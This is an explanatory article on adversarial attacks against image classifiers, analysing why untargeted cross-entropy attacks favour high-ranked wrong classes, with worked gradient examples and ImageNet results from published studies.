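# Why Untargeted Attacks with Cross-Entropy Loss Drift toward One Wrong Class

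## Classifiers, cross-entropy and untargeted attacks

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "cat", "dog" or "lorry". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples. Changing a picture in a way that a person would hardly notice can make the network give a wrong class. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example, and the procedure that finds it an attack.

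NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls an attack targeted if it succeeds only when the model outputs a class the attacker chose beforehand, and untargeted if any wrong class counts as success. Although any wrong class would do, an untargeted attack that uses cross-entropy, the loss function used to train most classifiers, often ends in one particular wrong class.

### From scores to losses

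For each picture $x$ the network computes one raw score per class, the logit $z_i$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The classifier's answer is the class with the highest logit, which is also the class with the highest probability. Cross-entropy loss looks at one of these probabilities only, that of the true class $y$:

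$$\mathrm{CE} = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

Training lowers this number by adjusting the network's weights. An attacker raises it by adjusting the picture.

A second loss compares two logits directly. The margin loss is the logit of the leading rival (the highest-scoring wrong class) minus the logit of the true class:

$$\mathrm{margin} = \max_{j \neq y} z_j - z_y$$

The margin loss is negative while the classifier is right and positive once it is wrong. It is also called the CW loss, after Carlini and Wagner. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) compared seven objectives for targeted attacks, and a difference of logits did best while cross-entropy did worst. The attack had to balance the loss against the size of the change, and no fixed weighting of the two suited cross-entropy throughout the search. The gap is smaller when the attacker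 only has to keep the change within a fixed limit. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) reports that the two losses perform about equally well for most models, with the margin loss slightly ahead in some cases.

*Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2022) uses an example with three classes and logits of 1.0, 0.2 and −1.2. Suppose the classes are cat, dog and lorry, and the picture shows a cat. Softmax gives probabilities of 0.64, 0.29 and 0.07, so the classifier is right, and dog is the wrong class with the highest probability. Cross-entropy is −log 0.64, or about 0.45, and the margin loss is 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.8.

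### How a gradient attack works

The attacker wants a wrong label, but the label stays the same over wide regions of possible pictures and then flips, so it doesn't show which way to change the picture. Gradient attacks instead increase a smooth substitute, usually the cross-entropy loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to the picture shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss.

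The simplest version, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step in that direction. It is cheap, but as *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes in its survey of the field, it underestimates how vulnerable a model is in the worst case. Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the one large step with many small ones. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the reference method, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it as the standard benchmark attack. Its rule is

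$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x \mathrm{CE}(x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection, which returns the picture to the set of allowed changes. Usually, each pixel may change by at most $\varepsilon$.

If a pixel has brightness 100 on the usual scale from 0 to 255 and the allowance is 8, it may range from 92 to 108. The attack starts it at a random value in that range, say 107. If the gradient is positive, a step of 2 takes it to 109, and the projection pulls it back to 108. The attack updates every pixel this way at once, then computes a new gradient at the new picture and repeats. Despite its name, the procedure ascends the loss. Attackers commonly run it several times from different random starts and keep any run that produces a wrong label.

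Random restarts hint that the final loss does not determine the final label. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of five test images, and the final cross-entropy values for each image were close together. In their wider survey of such end points, however, the perturbations were far apart, at angles close to 90 degrees. Similar losses at distant end points do not show whether the runs reached the same class.

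PGD becomes a targeted attack if the attacker picks a class $t$ and minimizes the cross-entropy of $t$ instead of maximizing the cross-entropy of $y$. Carlini and Wagner regard the untargeted attack as a faster and often less accurate substitute for running a targeted attack on every wrong class and keeping the closest result. On that view, an untargeted attack should end in the class that is easiest to reach. But the PGD rule doesn't compare the classes, so it is not obvious that the attack will end there.

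### The puzzle

Cross-entropy depends only on the true class's probability. An attack that only lowers confidence in the true class therefore treats all the wrong classes as interchangeable, as Tariolle and Yger (2026) note in *Opportunistic Target Selection*. For example, three altered versions of the cat picture that each reduce the probability of cat to 0.40 have the same loss, however the remaining 0.60 is divided among the wrong classes.

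| Dog | Lorry | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | Label given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.22 | dog |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.22 | lorry |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.92 | −0.29 | cat |

Cross-entropy is the same in all three rows, even though the attack has failed in the last. The margin loss separates success from failure, but it has the same value whether the predicted label is dog or lorry. Cross-entropy leaves the label more ambiguous when there are many classes. A true-class probability above one half guarantees a correct label, and in a 1,000-class problem only a probability below 0.001 guarantees a wrong one. Between these values, the label depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes.

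The wrong answers mostly fall in classes that the model had already ranked highly for the original photograph. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) collected 289,244 adversarial examples made from 19,025 photographs in ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 classes. About 71% of them received a label that had been among the top five predictions for the original photograph. Four of those five places belong to wrong classes, so an even spread over the 999 wrong classes would have put about 0.4% there.

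That figure comes from a collection of attacks that steered each photograph toward a chosen class on one network. The researchers then checked how a different network labeled the photographs and counted any wrong class as a success. The result is good evidence that adversarial errors cluster, but weaker evidence about cross-entropy, because the pattern also held for Carlini and Wagner's attack, which uses a difference of logits.

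Explaining the drift requires distinguishing the loss's value from its gradient. Two images can have equal cross-entropy but gradients that point in different directions, because the gradient, unlike the loss's value, depends on the probabilities of the individual wrong classes.

### Three meanings of "nearest class"

The usual short answer is that the attack goes to the nearest class, but "nearest" has at least three meanings here, and papers often switch between them.

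The "nearest" wrong class can mean the one with the highest logit, as when Tariolle and Yger describe the margin loss as tracking the nearest competitor. It can also mean the one whose decision boundary is closest, so that the smallest change to the picture produces that label, or the one most similar in meaning, as one breed of dog is to another. Zhang and colleagues treat the first and third meanings as the same. They write that cross-entropy tends to move a picture toward a "semantically close" class, and they identify such classes as those with relatively high logits. However, their three-class calculation uses only logits, so its result doesn't depend on what the classes mean.

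A linear classifier shows why a high score and a close boundary can come apart. Let each logit be $z_j = w_j \cdot x + b_j$, where $w_j$ is a list of weights and $b_j$ a constant. The boundary between the true class and rival $j$ lies where their logits are equal. To get there the attacker must close the gap $z_y - z_j$, and the fastest possible rate of closing it, per unit of distance moved, is the length of the difference between the two weight vectors. The distance is therefore

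$$d_j = \frac{z_y - z_j}{\lVert w_y - w_j \rVert}$$

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) uses this formula in an attack. It computes the distance for each rival and steps toward the rival with the smallest distance.

If the cat example has just two pixels, both at zero, the logits equal the constants: 1.0 for cat, 0.2 for dog and −1.2 for lorry. Suppose the weights are (0, 0) for cat, (1, 0) for dog and (0, 4) for lorry. Dog's logit is 0.8 below cat's and rises by one per unit of change in the first pixel, so the boundary between them is 0.8 away. Lorry's logit is 2.2 below cat's but rises by four per unit of change in the second pixel, so its boundary with cat is only 0.55 away. The smallest change that fools the classifier therefore produces lorry, even though dog has the second-highest logit.

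Deep networks are not linear, so DeepFool treats the network as linear around the current picture, takes a step and recalculates. The DeepFool paper describes the method as greedy, with no guarantee of finding the smallest change that alters the predicted class. The distance to a rival class's boundary still differs from the gap in scores, because it also depends on how quickly the rival's score can catch up as the picture changes.

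Neither formula includes similarity of meaning, which belongs to human categories. Ordinary training labels give no partial credit for confusing a lynx with a cougar. Similar things tend to look alike, and a network may well give them similar scores, but that has to be measured. Ozbulak and colleagues measured this with WordNet, a hierarchy that groups words by meaning. ImageNet has 13 classes of cats, wild and domestic, and 51.3% of the adversarial examples made from cat photographs got another cat label. An even spread across the wrong classes would have given 1.2%.

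### One image, many images and altered models

Suppose an attacker runs PGD on 100 photographs of cats, and in each run one rival class takes the lead early and keeps it to the end. Each run then shows commitment, meaning that the attack on a single image settles on one rival class. If 90 of the runs end in "dog", they also show concentration, meaning that attacked images of one or more true classes end mostly in the same few wrong classes. If the runs instead settle on 60 different rivals, there is still commitment but little concentration.

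Commitment and concentration do not imply each other. An attack could pass through several rivals and still end in "dog" for nearly every photograph. They also require different evidence, since commitment can only be established by following the leading rival step by step through a run, whereas concentration shows up in a table of final labels. The 71% from Ozbulak and colleagues is not enough to establish either. It relates each final label to that photograph's own list of likely classes, and it could be just as high if every photograph had a different list.

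The attacks described so far change the input and leave the model fixed. NIST classes these as evasion, meaning attacks on a model already in use. In a backdoor attack, the attacker changes the model by interfering with its training, so that it behaves normally on ordinary inputs but misbehaves when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a classifier of US street signs that mistook stop signs for speed-limit signs whenever a special sticker was present. After the network was retrained for another task, the trigger still cut accuracy by 25% on average.

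PGD optimizes each image separately, so the result for one has no effect on the next, whereas a backdoor has to work through a single set of weights shared by all triggered inputs. Concentration on one wrong class in a backdoored model may therefore have a cause that is absent from attacks on individual images.

### Overconfidence and shortcuts

Two explanations come up often when attacks favour one class. The first is overconfidence. A classifier is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues write in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) that 80 of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be correct. An overconfident classifier is right less often than its probabilities imply. Guo and colleagues found overconfidence in a 110-layer network but not in an older 5-layer one. Their explanation is that a network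 that already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can still lower cross-entropy by raising its confidence. It usually does this by producing larger logits. Multiplying the logits of the cat example by ten keeps the ranking the same but raises the probability of cat from 0.64 to 0.9997. Large logits alone do not prove overconfidence, because it also depends on accuracy. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that most models were slightly overconfident on data like their training data, and more so as the data became less like it.

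The second is shortcut learning. A shortcut is an easy solution that satisfies the training objective without doing what the designer intended. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small network trained to tell stars from moons, on pictures where stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures of the same kind, but no better than guessing when the positions changed. It had learned location and ignored shape, since nothing in the training data marked shape as the intended cue. Geirhos and colleagues connect the problem to cross-entropy, which does little to make a network learn more once it has found one simple predictor. They regard adversarial examples as at least partly a consequence of shortcuts.

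## How the cross-entropy gradient favours a rival class: an experiment on ImageNet

A cross-entropy attack favours some wrong classes over others because of the derivative of the loss, even if the classifier is well calibrated and free of shortcuts. In 2022 Zhang and colleagues used that derivative to explain why attacks with different losses behave differently, and they measured where the attacks ended on ImageNet photographs.

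### From the loss to its gradient

Cross-entropy is $-z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$. If one logit $z_i$ rises slightly, the logarithm grows at the rate $e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, which is the probability $p_i$. The term $-z_y$ changes only if $i$ is the true class, and then at the rate −1. The gradient on the logits is therefore

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathrm{CE}}{\partial z_i} = p_i - Y_i$$

where $Y$ is the one-hot label, a list with 1 for the true class and 0 for every other class. For the cat picture, with probabilities of 0.64, 0.29 and 0.07, the gradient is (−0.36, 0.29, 0.07). An attacker who could change the logits directly would lower cat and raise both rivals, with dog rising four times as fast as lorry.

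The gradients also differ between the altered cat pictures that had the same loss. When dog has probability 0.50 and lorry 0.10, the gradient for cat, dog and lorry is (−0.60, 0.50, 0.10). Swapping the two probabilities changes it to (−0.60, 0.10, 0.50), so each attack favours the rival class that already has the higher probability.

A real attacker can only change pixels. By the chain rule, the gradient on the picture is

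$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = \sum_i (p_i - Y_i)\, \nabla_x z_i = \sum_{j \neq y} p_j \left( \nabla_x z_j - \nabla_x z_y \right)$$

The last form holds because the wrong classes' probabilities add up to $1 - p_y$. Each bracket is the direction that most quickly closes the gap between the true class and one rival. Cross-entropy sums these directions, weighting each by the rival's current probability, whereas the margin loss uses only the leading rival's bracket, with a weight of one.

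With 1,000 classes, most of the weights are tiny. *Enhancing Model Interpretability with Local Attribution over Global Exploration* (2024), a paper on explaining what a network's predictions depend on, warns that an untargeted attack may therefore neglect information about the other classes. The paper adds targeted attacks to compensate.

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, rearrange the sum by rank, which makes the link to the margin loss easier to see. For the cat picture their version is

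$$0.36\,(\nabla_x z_{\text{dog}} - \nabla_x z_{\text{cat}}) + 0.07\,(\nabla_x z_{\text{lorry}} - \nabla_x z_{\text{dog}})$$

The part with weight 0.36 points in the same direction as the margin loss's gradient, and the part with weight 0.07 raises lorry relative to dog. So while the classifier still labels the image correctly, a cross-entropy attack is a margin attack plus a pull toward lower-ranked rivals, and the pull is weak when those rivals have little probability.

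### A lead that grows

Suppose the attacker could add the gradient directly to the logits. After each step, softmax gives new probabilities, which give a new gradient. Three steps from the logits that Zhang and colleagues use give the following values.

| Step | Cat logit | Dog logit | Lorry logit | Dog's lead over lorry | Probabilities (cat, dog, lorry) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.20 | −1.20 | 1.40 | 0.64, 0.29, 0.07 |
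| 1 | 0.64 | 0.49 | −1.13 | 1.62 | 0.49, 0.42, 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.91 | −1.05 | 1.96 | 0.29, 0.62, 0.09 |
| 3 | −0.58 | 1.54 | −0.96 | 2.49 | 0.10, 0.83, 0.07 |

Dog overtakes cat at step 2. Dog's logit lead over lorry grows at every step by the difference between their probabilities, which is 0.22 at the start, 0.34 after one step and 0.54 after two. As the lead widens, this difference increases, so the lead grows faster. At step 3 lorry loses probability even though the gradient is still raising its logit, because dog's logit is rising much faster.

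Research on training language models has found a similar effect, called "squeezing". *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) reports that when a training step lowers the probability of one chosen output, most of the lost probability goes to whichever other output was most probable before the step, and that output is certain to gain. According to *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026), Ren and Sutherland showed in 2025 that the effect appears even in multiclass logistic regression, which has no hidden layers, so it does not depend on a large network. These papers change a model's weights, whereas an attacker changes its input, but in both cases softmax favours the most probable alternative.

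### Removing the preference

Zhang and colleagues proposed a loss that treats all the rivals alike. Relative cross-entropy (RCE) subtracts from the true class's cross-entropy the average cross-entropy over all $K$ classes:

$$\mathrm{RCE} = \mathrm{CE}(y) - \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathrm{CE}(k) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} z_k - z_y$$

The logarithm is the same in every cross-entropy term, so it cancels, and the loss becomes the average logit minus the true class's logit. Its gradient with respect to the logits is $1/K - Y_i$, which contains no probabilities. For the cat picture, it is (−0.67, 0.33, 0.33) at every step.

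One step gives logits of 0.33, 0.53 and −0.87, and two steps give −0.33, 0.87 and −0.53. Both rivals rise at the same rate, so dog's lead over lorry stays at 1.40, and dog wins because it started ahead. The runner-up's initial lead is therefore enough to explain why it wins in this example, and the lead does not need to grow.

On real networks, the rival classes' logits have almost no effect on RCE. Zhang and colleagues found that a classifier's logits nearly always add up to about zero. For ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer image classifier, the sum averaged 0.01, while the logits' absolute values added up to about 1,830. If the sum stays at zero, the average logit drops out of the RCE formula, and the attack only lowers the true class's logit.

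### Before and after the label changes

The weights in the cross-entropy gradient add up to $1 - p_y$, so the gradient is small when the classifier is nearly certain of the right answer. If the cat picture's logits were ten times as large, the weights would add up to about 0.0003. PGD uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient, so in exact arithmetic a small gradient would not hinder it. However, a computer may round very small gradients to zero.

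The gradient is strong once the attack has succeeded, because the rivals' weights add up to nearly one as the true class's probability approaches zero. Most of that weight belongs to the class the model now predicts. In the example, dog's share of the rivals' combined weight rises from 80% at the start to 92% after three steps. The direction of a successful cross-entropy attack therefore becomes increasingly close to that of a margin attack on the same rival.

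In a targeted attack, by contrast, the attacker minimizes the cross-entropy of a chosen class, and the gradient fades as the model becomes nearly certain of that class. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) reports that the chosen class's lead grows quickly at first and then levels off. In an untargeted attack, the gradient doesn't fade as the attack succeeds. If the attack runs for a fixed number of steps, it keeps changing the picture long after the label has become wrong, and the final label may differ from the first wrong one.

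### From logits to pixels

Nobody can add a gradient directly to the logits of a real classifier, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. A change to the pixels moves all the logits at once, by amounts that depend on the network. For a small step of size $\eta$ along the cross-entropy gradient, the logit of class $k$ changes by approximately

$$\Delta z_k \approx \eta \sum_{j \neq y} p_j\, \nabla_x z_k \cdot \left( \nabla_x z_j - \nabla_x z_y \right)$$

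The probabilities still matter, but so do the products of the classes' gradients. A rival with a low probability can rise quickly if its logit responds strongly to changes in the pixels, and a rival that shares features with the true class may not rise at all.

The two-pixel classifier from the discussion of "nearest class" shows the effect of a strong response. Its weights are (0, 0) for cat, (1, 0) for dog and (0, 4) for lorry, and its starting logits are the same as before. The cross-entropy gradient on the pixels is about (0.29, 0.28). The two components are nearly equal because dog's larger probability offsets lorry's larger weight. PGD keeps only the signs, so a step of 0.1 brightens both pixels by 0.1, which adds 0.1 to dog's logit and 0.4 to lorry's. After six steps the logits are 0.8 for dog, 1.0 for cat and 1.2 for lorry, so the classifier labels the image as lorry.

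A margin attack on the same classifier changes the prediction to dog. While dog is the leading rival, the gradient of the margin loss is (1, 0), so the attack changes only the pixel that raises the dog logit, which passes the cat logit at the ninth step. In this example, the margin attack raises the logit of the leading rival, while the cross-entropy attack reaches the rival whose boundary is closer.

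Features shared between classes can also change the outcome. Suppose a picture has one adjustable pixel. Darkening it by one unit lowers the cat score by 2 and the dog score by 1, because dogs and cats look alike, and doesn't change the lorry score. An attack using any of the three losses darkens the pixel. Once the change exceeds 0.8, dog overtakes cat and the label is wrong. If the attack continues past 1.4, dog falls below lorry and the label changes to lorry, because the attack has removed evidence for dog as well as cat.

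### The experiment

Zhang and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 with 1,000 pictures, labelled with ImageNet's classes, from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks. They used PGD without the random start. Each attack took 20 steps of 4 brightness levels out of 255, and no pixel could end more than 16 levels from its original value.

Cross-entropy, the margin loss and RCE all fooled the network on every picture, so success rates could not distinguish them. Zhang and colleagues therefore introduced the interest class rank. In an untargeted attack, this is the true class's position among the 1,000 classes after the attack. A rank of 1 means the attack failed, and a rank of 1,000 means the network now assigns every other class a higher probability.

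They also reported the new label's old rank, a measure from *FDA* (Ganeshan, B.S. and Babu, 2019). This is where the final wrong label ranked by probability before the attack. If an attack changes the prediction for a picture from cat to dog, and dog was originally the second most likely class, the new label's old rank is 2.

| What the attack optimizes | True class's mean rank after the attack | New label's mean old rank |
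|---|---|---|
| Margin loss (CW) | 391 | 21 |
| Cross-entropy | 753 | 160 |
| RCE | 1,000 | 571 |
| Probability of the least likely class | 491 | 889 |

The bottom row shows why both measures are useful. Its attack steers each picture toward the class the network originally ranked least likely, so the new label comes from near the bottom of the original ranking, but the true class falls less far than it does with cross-entropy. Ganeshan and colleagues had seen the same trade-off, in which attacks either ended in a similar class or reached a very different one but left the original class ranked fairly high.

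The final classes under the three untargeted losses rank in the order that the gradients predict. The margin loss puts all its weight on the leading rival, and its attacks end in classes that had ranked highly. RCE gives the leading rival no extra weight, so its attacks end in classes much further down the ranking. Cross-entropy falls between the two.

If attackers could change logits directly, the runner-up would win under all three losses, as dog did, and the new label's old rank would always be 2. Instead, the mean old ranks are 21, 160 and 571. A wrong class picked at random would have a mean old rank of 501, so RCE attacks, with a mean of 571, ended in classes that were on average less likely than a random choice. A plausible explanation is that an attack that does little except lower the true class's logit also lowers the logits of classes that share its features, and those classes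 tend to start near the top. Zhang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### What a mean rank of 160 says about the "nearest class"

The mean old rank of 160 is far below 501, so cross-entropy favours classes that the network had already ranked as likely. The mean is also too high for the attack to always end in the original runner-up.

The mean does not show how often the claim fails, because a few very high ranks can dominate it. It would be 160 if every attack ended in the class ranked 160th, but also if 80% of the attacks ended in the runner-up and the other 20% in classes with an average rank of 792. Zhang and colleagues published neither the median nor the spread, so their result is compatible with the strong preference for the original top five that Ozbulak and colleagues found, although the two studies used different attacks and selected their pictures differently.

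The mean old rank also depends on how much the attacker may change the image. When Zhang and colleagues reduced the limit from 16 brightness levels to 4, the mean fell from 160 to 75 for cross-entropy, from 21 to 5 for the margin loss and from 571 to 477 for RCE. Ganeshan and colleagues also used a limit of 4, with five steps, on five normally trained ImageNet networks. They attacked the label that the network had predicted, which was not always the correct one. Their means ranged from 21 to 124 for cross-entropy and from 5 to 59 for the margin loss, and cross-entropy again had the higher mean on every network.

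Larger changes thus lead to less likely classes, as in the one-pixel example, where the label changed to dog and then to lorry. All of Zhang and colleagues' attacks could run for 20 steps, so some may have reached a highly ranked class early and left it later. The mean old rank describes only the end of the run, so it is not evidence of commitment or concentration.

Old rank also measures only one kind of nearness, by which the nearest rival is the one with the highest logit. In the two-pixel example, the lorry ranked last among the three classes but had the closest boundary. A class far down the ranking can also be related in meaning to the original class. ImageNet has more than a hundred breeds of dog, so a photograph of a dog could end in a class ranked 100th that is still a dog breed.

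### Temperature as a dial between the losses

Margin loss, cross-entropy and RCE belong to one family. To move between them, the attacker divides every logit by a number $T$, called the temperature, before applying softmax. The gradient on the logits becomes

$$\frac{1}{T}\left( p_i^{(T)} - Y_i \right)$$

where $p_i^{(T)}$ is the probability computed from the divided logits. The factor $1/T$ has no effect on an attack that uses only signs. The effect comes from the way temperature divides the weight among the rivals. In the cat example, dog's weight is $e^{1.4/T}$ times lorry's. A low temperature makes that ratio enormous, so nearly all the weight goes to the leading rival, as in the margin loss. At a high temperature the ratio approaches one, as in RCE. Ordinary cross-entropy has a temperature of 1.

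The table sets dog's share of the rivals' weight in the three-class example beside the true class's mean rank in the ImageNet experiment.

| Loss or temperature | Dog's share of the weight | True class's mean rank after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Margin loss (CW) | 100% | 56 |
| 1/100 | over 99% | 77 |
| 1/8 | over 99% | 347 |
| 1/4 | over 99% | 394 |
| 1/2 | 94% | 492 |
| 1 (cross-entropy) | 80% | 753 |
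| 2 | 67% | 947 |
| 4 | 59% | 988 |
| 8 | 54% | 1,000 |
| RCE | 50% | 1,000 |

The true class falls further as the temperature rises, and by a temperature of 8, cross-entropy is practically indistinguishable from RCE.

At the other end of the scale, the results for the margin loss are inconsistent. Zhang and colleagues report a mean rank of 56 for the true class here but 391 in their main comparison, and they don't explain the difference. If 391 is correct, a temperature of 1/4 already matches the margin loss, and the much lower rank at 1/100 needs another explanation, perhaps rounding. If 56 is correct, the gap between the margin loss and cross-entropy is wider than the main results suggest. With either figure, the margin loss gives a lower mean rank than cross-entropy, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

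Overconfidence from large logits has the same effect as a low temperature. A network whose logits are ten times as large gives the same cross-entropy gradient as the original network at a temperature of 0.1. Large logits therefore concentrate the attack further on the leading rival, which it already favours at ordinary logit values. They also shrink the gradient while the classifier is still right.

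### Transfer to other networks and later tests

Zhang and colleagues developed RCE mainly for transfer attacks, in which the attacker makes an adversarial picture on one network and uses it against another. In their view, cross-entropy and the margin loss are weak because they fool the network quickly at the expense of moving the picture far from the true class. The distance gained on ResNet-50 carried over to DenseNet-121, another ImageNet classifier, where the true class had a mean rank of 15 with the margin loss, 34 with cross-entropy and 72 with RCE.

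However, the share of pictures that fooled DenseNet-121 was similar for all three losses, at 76.5% for the margin loss, 75.4% for cross-entropy and 75.8% for RCE. On four other networks, RCE's success rate was at most about five percentage points higher than the margin loss's and two and a half points higher than cross-entropy's. The preference for a leading rival therefore lowers the success rate only slightly for an attacker who wants any wrong label.

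*A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) lists RCE among the losses that improve transfer and describes it as strong on ranking measures. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023) report less favourable results for RCE in *Fuzziness-tuned*. They compared it with a version of cross-entropy that has two adjustable settings, the temperature and a multiplier on the true class's logit. They tested six attack methods on ImageNet and two smaller datasets, with perturbations limited to 8 brightness levels.

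The adjustable loss fooled the other networks more often than RCE in all 42 comparisons. For ImageNet images generated on ResNet-50 with the basic iterative attack, the average success rate was 25.3% for the adjustable loss and 21.0% for RCE. The gaps ranged from less than half a percentage point to about 21 points. The comparison favours the adjustable loss somewhat, because Yang and colleagues chose its settings by how well they worked on the networks under attack, while RCE has no settings to adjust. They also counted only whether the label was wrong, so their results do not contradict the earlier finding that RCE pushes the true class furthest down.

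The two groups agree on temperature. Yang and colleagues also derived RCE as the limit of cross-entropy at very high temperature, and the success rates of their targeted attacks approached RCE's as they raised the temperature. But they explain the benefit differently, arguing that nearly equal weights keep the attack's direction steadier from one point to another. Their proof assumes that the classes' gradients with respect to the image are at right angles, so that raising one class's score does not affect the rest. Classes that share features break that assumption. Yang and colleagues also did not record which wrong labels their attacks produced.

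## Which wrong labels appear: similar classes and universal perturbations

Average ranks show how far down its list a network goes for a wrong label, but not which label it picks. On ImageNet, the wrong label is often similar to the right one. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) complained that untargeted attacks on ImageNet can produce "uninteresting misclassifications", such as mistaking one breed of sled dog for another. They saw no such problem on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten clearly different classes, although models trained on it also tend to confuse certain pairs of classes.

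Their remedy was to aim at the class the network considers least likely for the original picture. If that class is $y_{LL}$, the attack lowers its cross-entropy step by step, as in targeted PGD:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x \mathrm{CE}(x^t, y_{LL})\right)\right)$$

For a well-trained network, the least likely class is usually very different from the true one, so an attack that aims for it might get a dog labeled as an airplane. Kurakin and colleagues tried this attack on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with Inception v3, a standard classifier. The network misclassified most of them even when the allowed change was fairly small. An attacker can therefore aim for a very different class without losing much success, at least when they can compute gradients on the network under attack.

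### Where the labels land on ImageNet

Unlike the sled-dog anecdote, the top-five share of 71% from Ozbulak and colleagues is based on a large number of labels. The top-three share is 59.6%. One of those three classes is the correct one, so more than half of all errors went to the two highest-ranked wrong classes.

The adversarial examples came from a companion paper, *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* (Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues, 2021). It used seven networks and only photographs that all seven classified correctly. The researchers picked a wrong class at random and attacked one network, changing each pixel by at most 38 brightness levels. After every step, they checked whether any of the other six networks had changed its classification. If an attack failed, they tried another class, up to five times, and kept the smallest change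 that fooled each network.

Since the target was random, the attacker's choice can't explain why the labels cluster near the top. The stopping rule probably explains part of the clustering, because keeping the smallest successful change records the first wrong label a network gives, and longer attacks tend to reach less likely classes. The 71% is therefore probably higher than it would be for attacks that run for a fixed number of steps.

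Ozbulak and colleagues also sorted the photographs by their WordNet group and checked how often the new label stayed in the same group. For some of their groups, the table compares this rate with the rate expected if the new labels were spread evenly over the 999 wrong classes.

| Group of the original photograph | Classes in the group | New label in the same group | Even spread | New label in the original top five |
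|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canines | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% | 75.7% |
| Birds | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% | 71.3% |
| Snakes | 17 | 53.1% | 1.6% | 77.1% |
| Motor vehicles | 22 | 47.2% | 2.1% | 79.3% |
| Aircraft | 4 | 15.4% | 0.3% | 62.2% |
| Mechanisms | 12 | 1.6% | 1.1% | 63.8% |

Attacked photographs of animals mostly received the labels of similar animals, but photographs of mechanisms (last row) almost never received the label of another mechanism. Even so, 63.8% of the mechanisms' new labels had been among the network's top five classes for the original image. The network's ranking predicts the wrong label across all these groups, whereas similarity of meaning predicts it only where things with related names also look alike.

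### Why a success rate can mislead

Suppose an attack changes the labels of 100 out of 100 dog photographs. Its success rate is 100%, but if the new labels follow the pattern in the table, about 85 of them will still name a dog or a close relative. A user who only wants to know whether a picture contains a dog would count about 15 errors.

Canines also made up a larger share of the adversarial examples (18%) than of the photographs (13%), so a benchmark with many fine-grained classes makes many errors easy to cause. The choice of pictures matters too, because plain noise or a change of contrast was enough to make at least one of the seven networks mislabel about half of the 19,025 photographs. According to Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues, two random samples of 1,000 pictures can differ by up to 12.5% in how often attacks transfer between networks.

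One partial remedy is top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as wrong only if the true class is not among the model's five highest-ranked classes. When Kurakin and colleagues applied the fast gradient sign method with their smallest perturbation limits, ordinary accuracy fell by half and top-5 accuracy by about 40%. Ozbulak and colleagues prefer that researchers use the class hierarchy and report which labels appear. They call many of the errors plausible misclassifications, and doubt that confusing two brown dog breeds should count as much as misreading a road sign. But confusing two classes that are close in WordNet can still be harmful, as when a model labels a venomous cobra as a garter snake.

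### One pattern for many pictures

So far each picture has had its own attack. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single pattern $v$ that changes a network's answer for most pictures when added to them. The algorithm starts with a blank pattern and goes through a set of training pictures one at a time. If the current pattern already changes the label of picture $x_i$, the algorithm moves on. Otherwise it uses DeepFool to find a small extra change $\Delta v_i$ that takes $x_i + v$ across the nearest decision boundary, and updates the pattern:

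$$v \leftarrow \Pi\left(v + \Delta v_i\right)$$

The projection $\Pi$ keeps the pattern within its size limit. The algorithm repeats the passes until the pattern fools the desired share of the training pictures. No step uses a target class or cross-entropy.

The patterns were built from 10,000 training pictures and could change each pixel by at most 10 brightness levels. They changed the label of 77.8% to 93.7% of the ImageNet validation pictures, none of which were used to build them, depending on the network. For GoogLeNet, another ImageNet classifier, a pattern built from only 500 pictures still changed the label of more than 30% of the validation pictures, although 500 pictures cannot cover all 1,000 classes.

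Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew a graph of GoogLeNet's labels, with an arrow from class $i$ to class $j$ if the universal perturbation sent most pictures of class $i$ to $j$. The graph fell into separate pieces, and in each piece most of the arrows pointed to the same label, which they called a dominant label. These errors concentrated in an ordinary network with no backdoor, so when a backdoored model sends its errors to one class, the backdoor is not the only possible cause. The cross-entropy gradient can't be the cause here either, because DeepFool works with differences between logits.

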